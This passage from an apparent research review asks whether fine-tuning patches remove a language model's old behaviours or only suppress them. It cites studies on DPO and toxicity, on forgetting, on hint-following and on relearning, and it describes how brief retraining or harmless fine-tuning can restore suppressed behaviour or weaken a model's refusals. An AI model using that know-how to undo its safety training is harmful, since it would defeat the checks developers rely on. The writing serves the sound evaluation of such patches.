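The toxicity result has held up only in part. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the neurons most aligned with toxicity in four models to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from tiny shifts in neurons throughout the network, and nearly half of all neurons moved toward toxicity. Yang and colleagues still conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful behaviour. But a developer who checked only the neurons most aligned with toxicity would have missed most of what the training did.

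Similar overall activity in a model before and after a patch is weak evidence that the old rule survived. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left the overall geometry of a model's activity mostly unchanged but substantially altered the individual features that a separate tool extracted from it.

Old abilities do eventually fade. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but they could still interpret it. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

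The two processes depend differently on the learning rate, η. A steady push moves a weight a distance of about ηt in t steps, while random fluctuations move it only about η√t. Moving a weight a distance D therefore takes about

D/η steps under a steady push, and (D/η)² steps under random fluctuations.

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behaviour take three times as long to change and the internal representation nine times as long, and the experiments matched both predictions. So the representation faded through accumulated noise, which is undirected and could presumably wear away useful abilities too. A penalty that kept the weights near their starting values preserved the old representation. Developers who use such a penalty to protect other abilities during a patch may also be protecting the proxy rule.

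Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. It could recover French immediately until about step 100, after which relearning was much slower. However, this fine-tuning only removed French from the data. A patch directly contradicts the proxy rule, so it could change the internal computation sooner.

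### A repair that left the old circuit in use

The study closest to a patch is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which concerns models that change their answers because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The researchers trained two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to answer the same way with and without the hint. They compared four training methods on 1,213 questions, always with the hint first.

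All four methods reduced the influence of wrong hints, but where the training failed, hints still affected the answer through a few attention heads already known to carry them. Resetting those heads to their activity without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, about as much as in the original models. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

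The repair also depended on where the hint appeared in the prompt. When it came at the end, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors. Varying the hint's position during training made another method work for hints at the end too, but on the larger model it halved the benefit for hints at the start. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to rely less on hints without learning when to follow them. Plain behavioural tests revealed both problems. The swaps also showed that the remaining errors had the same cause as the original ones.

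Training can also override useful behaviour. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data can leave a model's internal refusal signal intact while the final layers make compliance more likely. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that removing neurons associated with reasoning made two reasoning models safer, while removing random neurons did not. Developers who find this pattern may only need to reactivate a behaviour the model already has.

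### Corrections that a model can recite but not use

A patch can also put the right information into a model without connecting it to the computation that should use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues taught language models new facts one at a time. For example, a model learned that a certain gene is expressed in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene. They then tested the model by asking which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos.

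One 3-billion-parameter model recalled 99.7% of the single facts but answered only 11.4% of the combined questions correctly. Dai and colleagues then copied its internal activity for the first item in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 54.2%. Copying activity from an unrelated fact gave 18.4%, and asking the model to reason step by step gave 28.8%. The 54.2% is an upper limit, because the researchers needed the right answers to choose the layers. But it shows that much of the missing information was already in the model, in layers where the model couldn't use it for reasoning.

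They suggest that training stalls because the loss almost vanishes once the model can recite each fact, so further training does little to make the fact usable elsewhere. If so, repeating the same corrective examples would help little. Accuracy on combined questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models with an added training objective that pulled the middle layers' activity toward that of later layers.

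### When two rules share a circuit

Earlier training can determine how precisely a patch works. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples that came before it. They trained some networks on an even mix of the two tasks throughout, and started others with 90% of one task before gradually moving to an even mix. All 100 networks with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on an even mix throughout.

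The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. Those trained on the even mix often refused the other task too, especially early on, because they had one shared circuit for both tasks and the refusal training built on it. The researchers identified this shared circuit by disabling the second layer's attention, which reduced the evenly trained networks' accuracy to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the other networks, accuracy fell to 2.1% on the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% on the last.

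In a second experiment, networks learned to write short profiles under rules such as "Bob must be a builder", from data that often broke the rules. After fine-tuning on only correct profiles, networks from both kinds of pretraining almost never broke a rule when writing freely. When prompts deliberately triggered a rule, the evenly trained networks broke it more often. These are tiny models, and few developers can redo pretraining for a patch. But shared circuits could explain why the same patch has a narrow effect in one model and a broader one in another.

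### Making relearning a fair test

If a behavior returns after very little retraining, that is strong evidence that the earlier training only suppressed it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), edits stopped a model from producing a memorized secret, but one to three training steps on the secret brought it back. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same confidence. A probe could read the secret perfectly throughout.

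Training on the answer itself makes recovery hard to interpret, because the model might be learning it again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) avoids this by training on related paragraphs that leave out the answers to the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text in the same format about different subjects restored forgotten information, while text on the same topic in a different format did not. The sorter's developers should therefore include in their test harmless messages written like the old failures, because a test that used only safety leaflets could miss a rule that is easy to restore.

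The unpatched model needs the same extra training as a comparison. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired models for 125 steps on harmless instructions, the models followed hints more often, but so did the original model. After subtracting that general rise, the researchers found no clear relapse. By contrast, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, made safer during pretraining, that resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats.

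### Objections to internal evidence

A component that matters may be one of several. Replacing Haseeb and Tahir's five heads never brought misalignment to zero, so other parts of the model must have contributed. If a second component takes over when developers disable the first, they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing.

Probes can find information that the model doesn't use. A probe for alarm words would probably succeed on a perfectly repaired sorter, because any model that is good at reading English represents the word "smoke". A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form. Probes are therefore most useful for suggesting where to try a swap.

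The most serious objection is that an overridden rule may do no harm. The repaired counting network got every possible list right, although part of its calculation favoured a wrong answer for seven 4s. Retraining only the last layer of an image network leaves the proxy feature in place but reduces its influence. If an override works on every input the model will receive, removing the old rule gains nothing and risks damaging something else.

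But developers can rarely confirm that it does, and later training can weaken the override. So whether an override is good enough depends partly on whether the model will be trained further. In a sorter whose weights stay fixed, the override has to work on customers' messages, but in a model that anyone can download and fine-tune, it also has to survive that fine-tuning.

### Accepting or rejecting a patch today

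Internal evidence currently gives stronger reasons to reject a patch than to accept one. None of these studies establishes a probe score or relearning speed below which a large model is safe from its old failure. Bruijns and colleagues came closest, finding that networks with more separate circuits tended to refuse the wrong task less often, but those networks had only a few layers.

The sorter's developers would have good reason to reject a patch if swapping the old alarm-word components corrected most of the remaining failures on held-out messages and random swaps did not. They should also reject it if a routine update brought back the old errors faster than the same update produced them in a comparison model that had never followed the rule.

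The developers should accept a patch only if it passes the behavioural tests on held-out families and with several seeds. Internal results can add some confidence if swapping the old components barely changes the scores on held-out messages and the old rule returns no faster than in the comparison model. If the behaviour is right but the old rule is plainly still there, the developers could reasonably release the sorter with its weights fixed and repeat the tests after every update. If a failure could injure someone, they should also keep a separate check on the messages the sorter sends to the routine queue.
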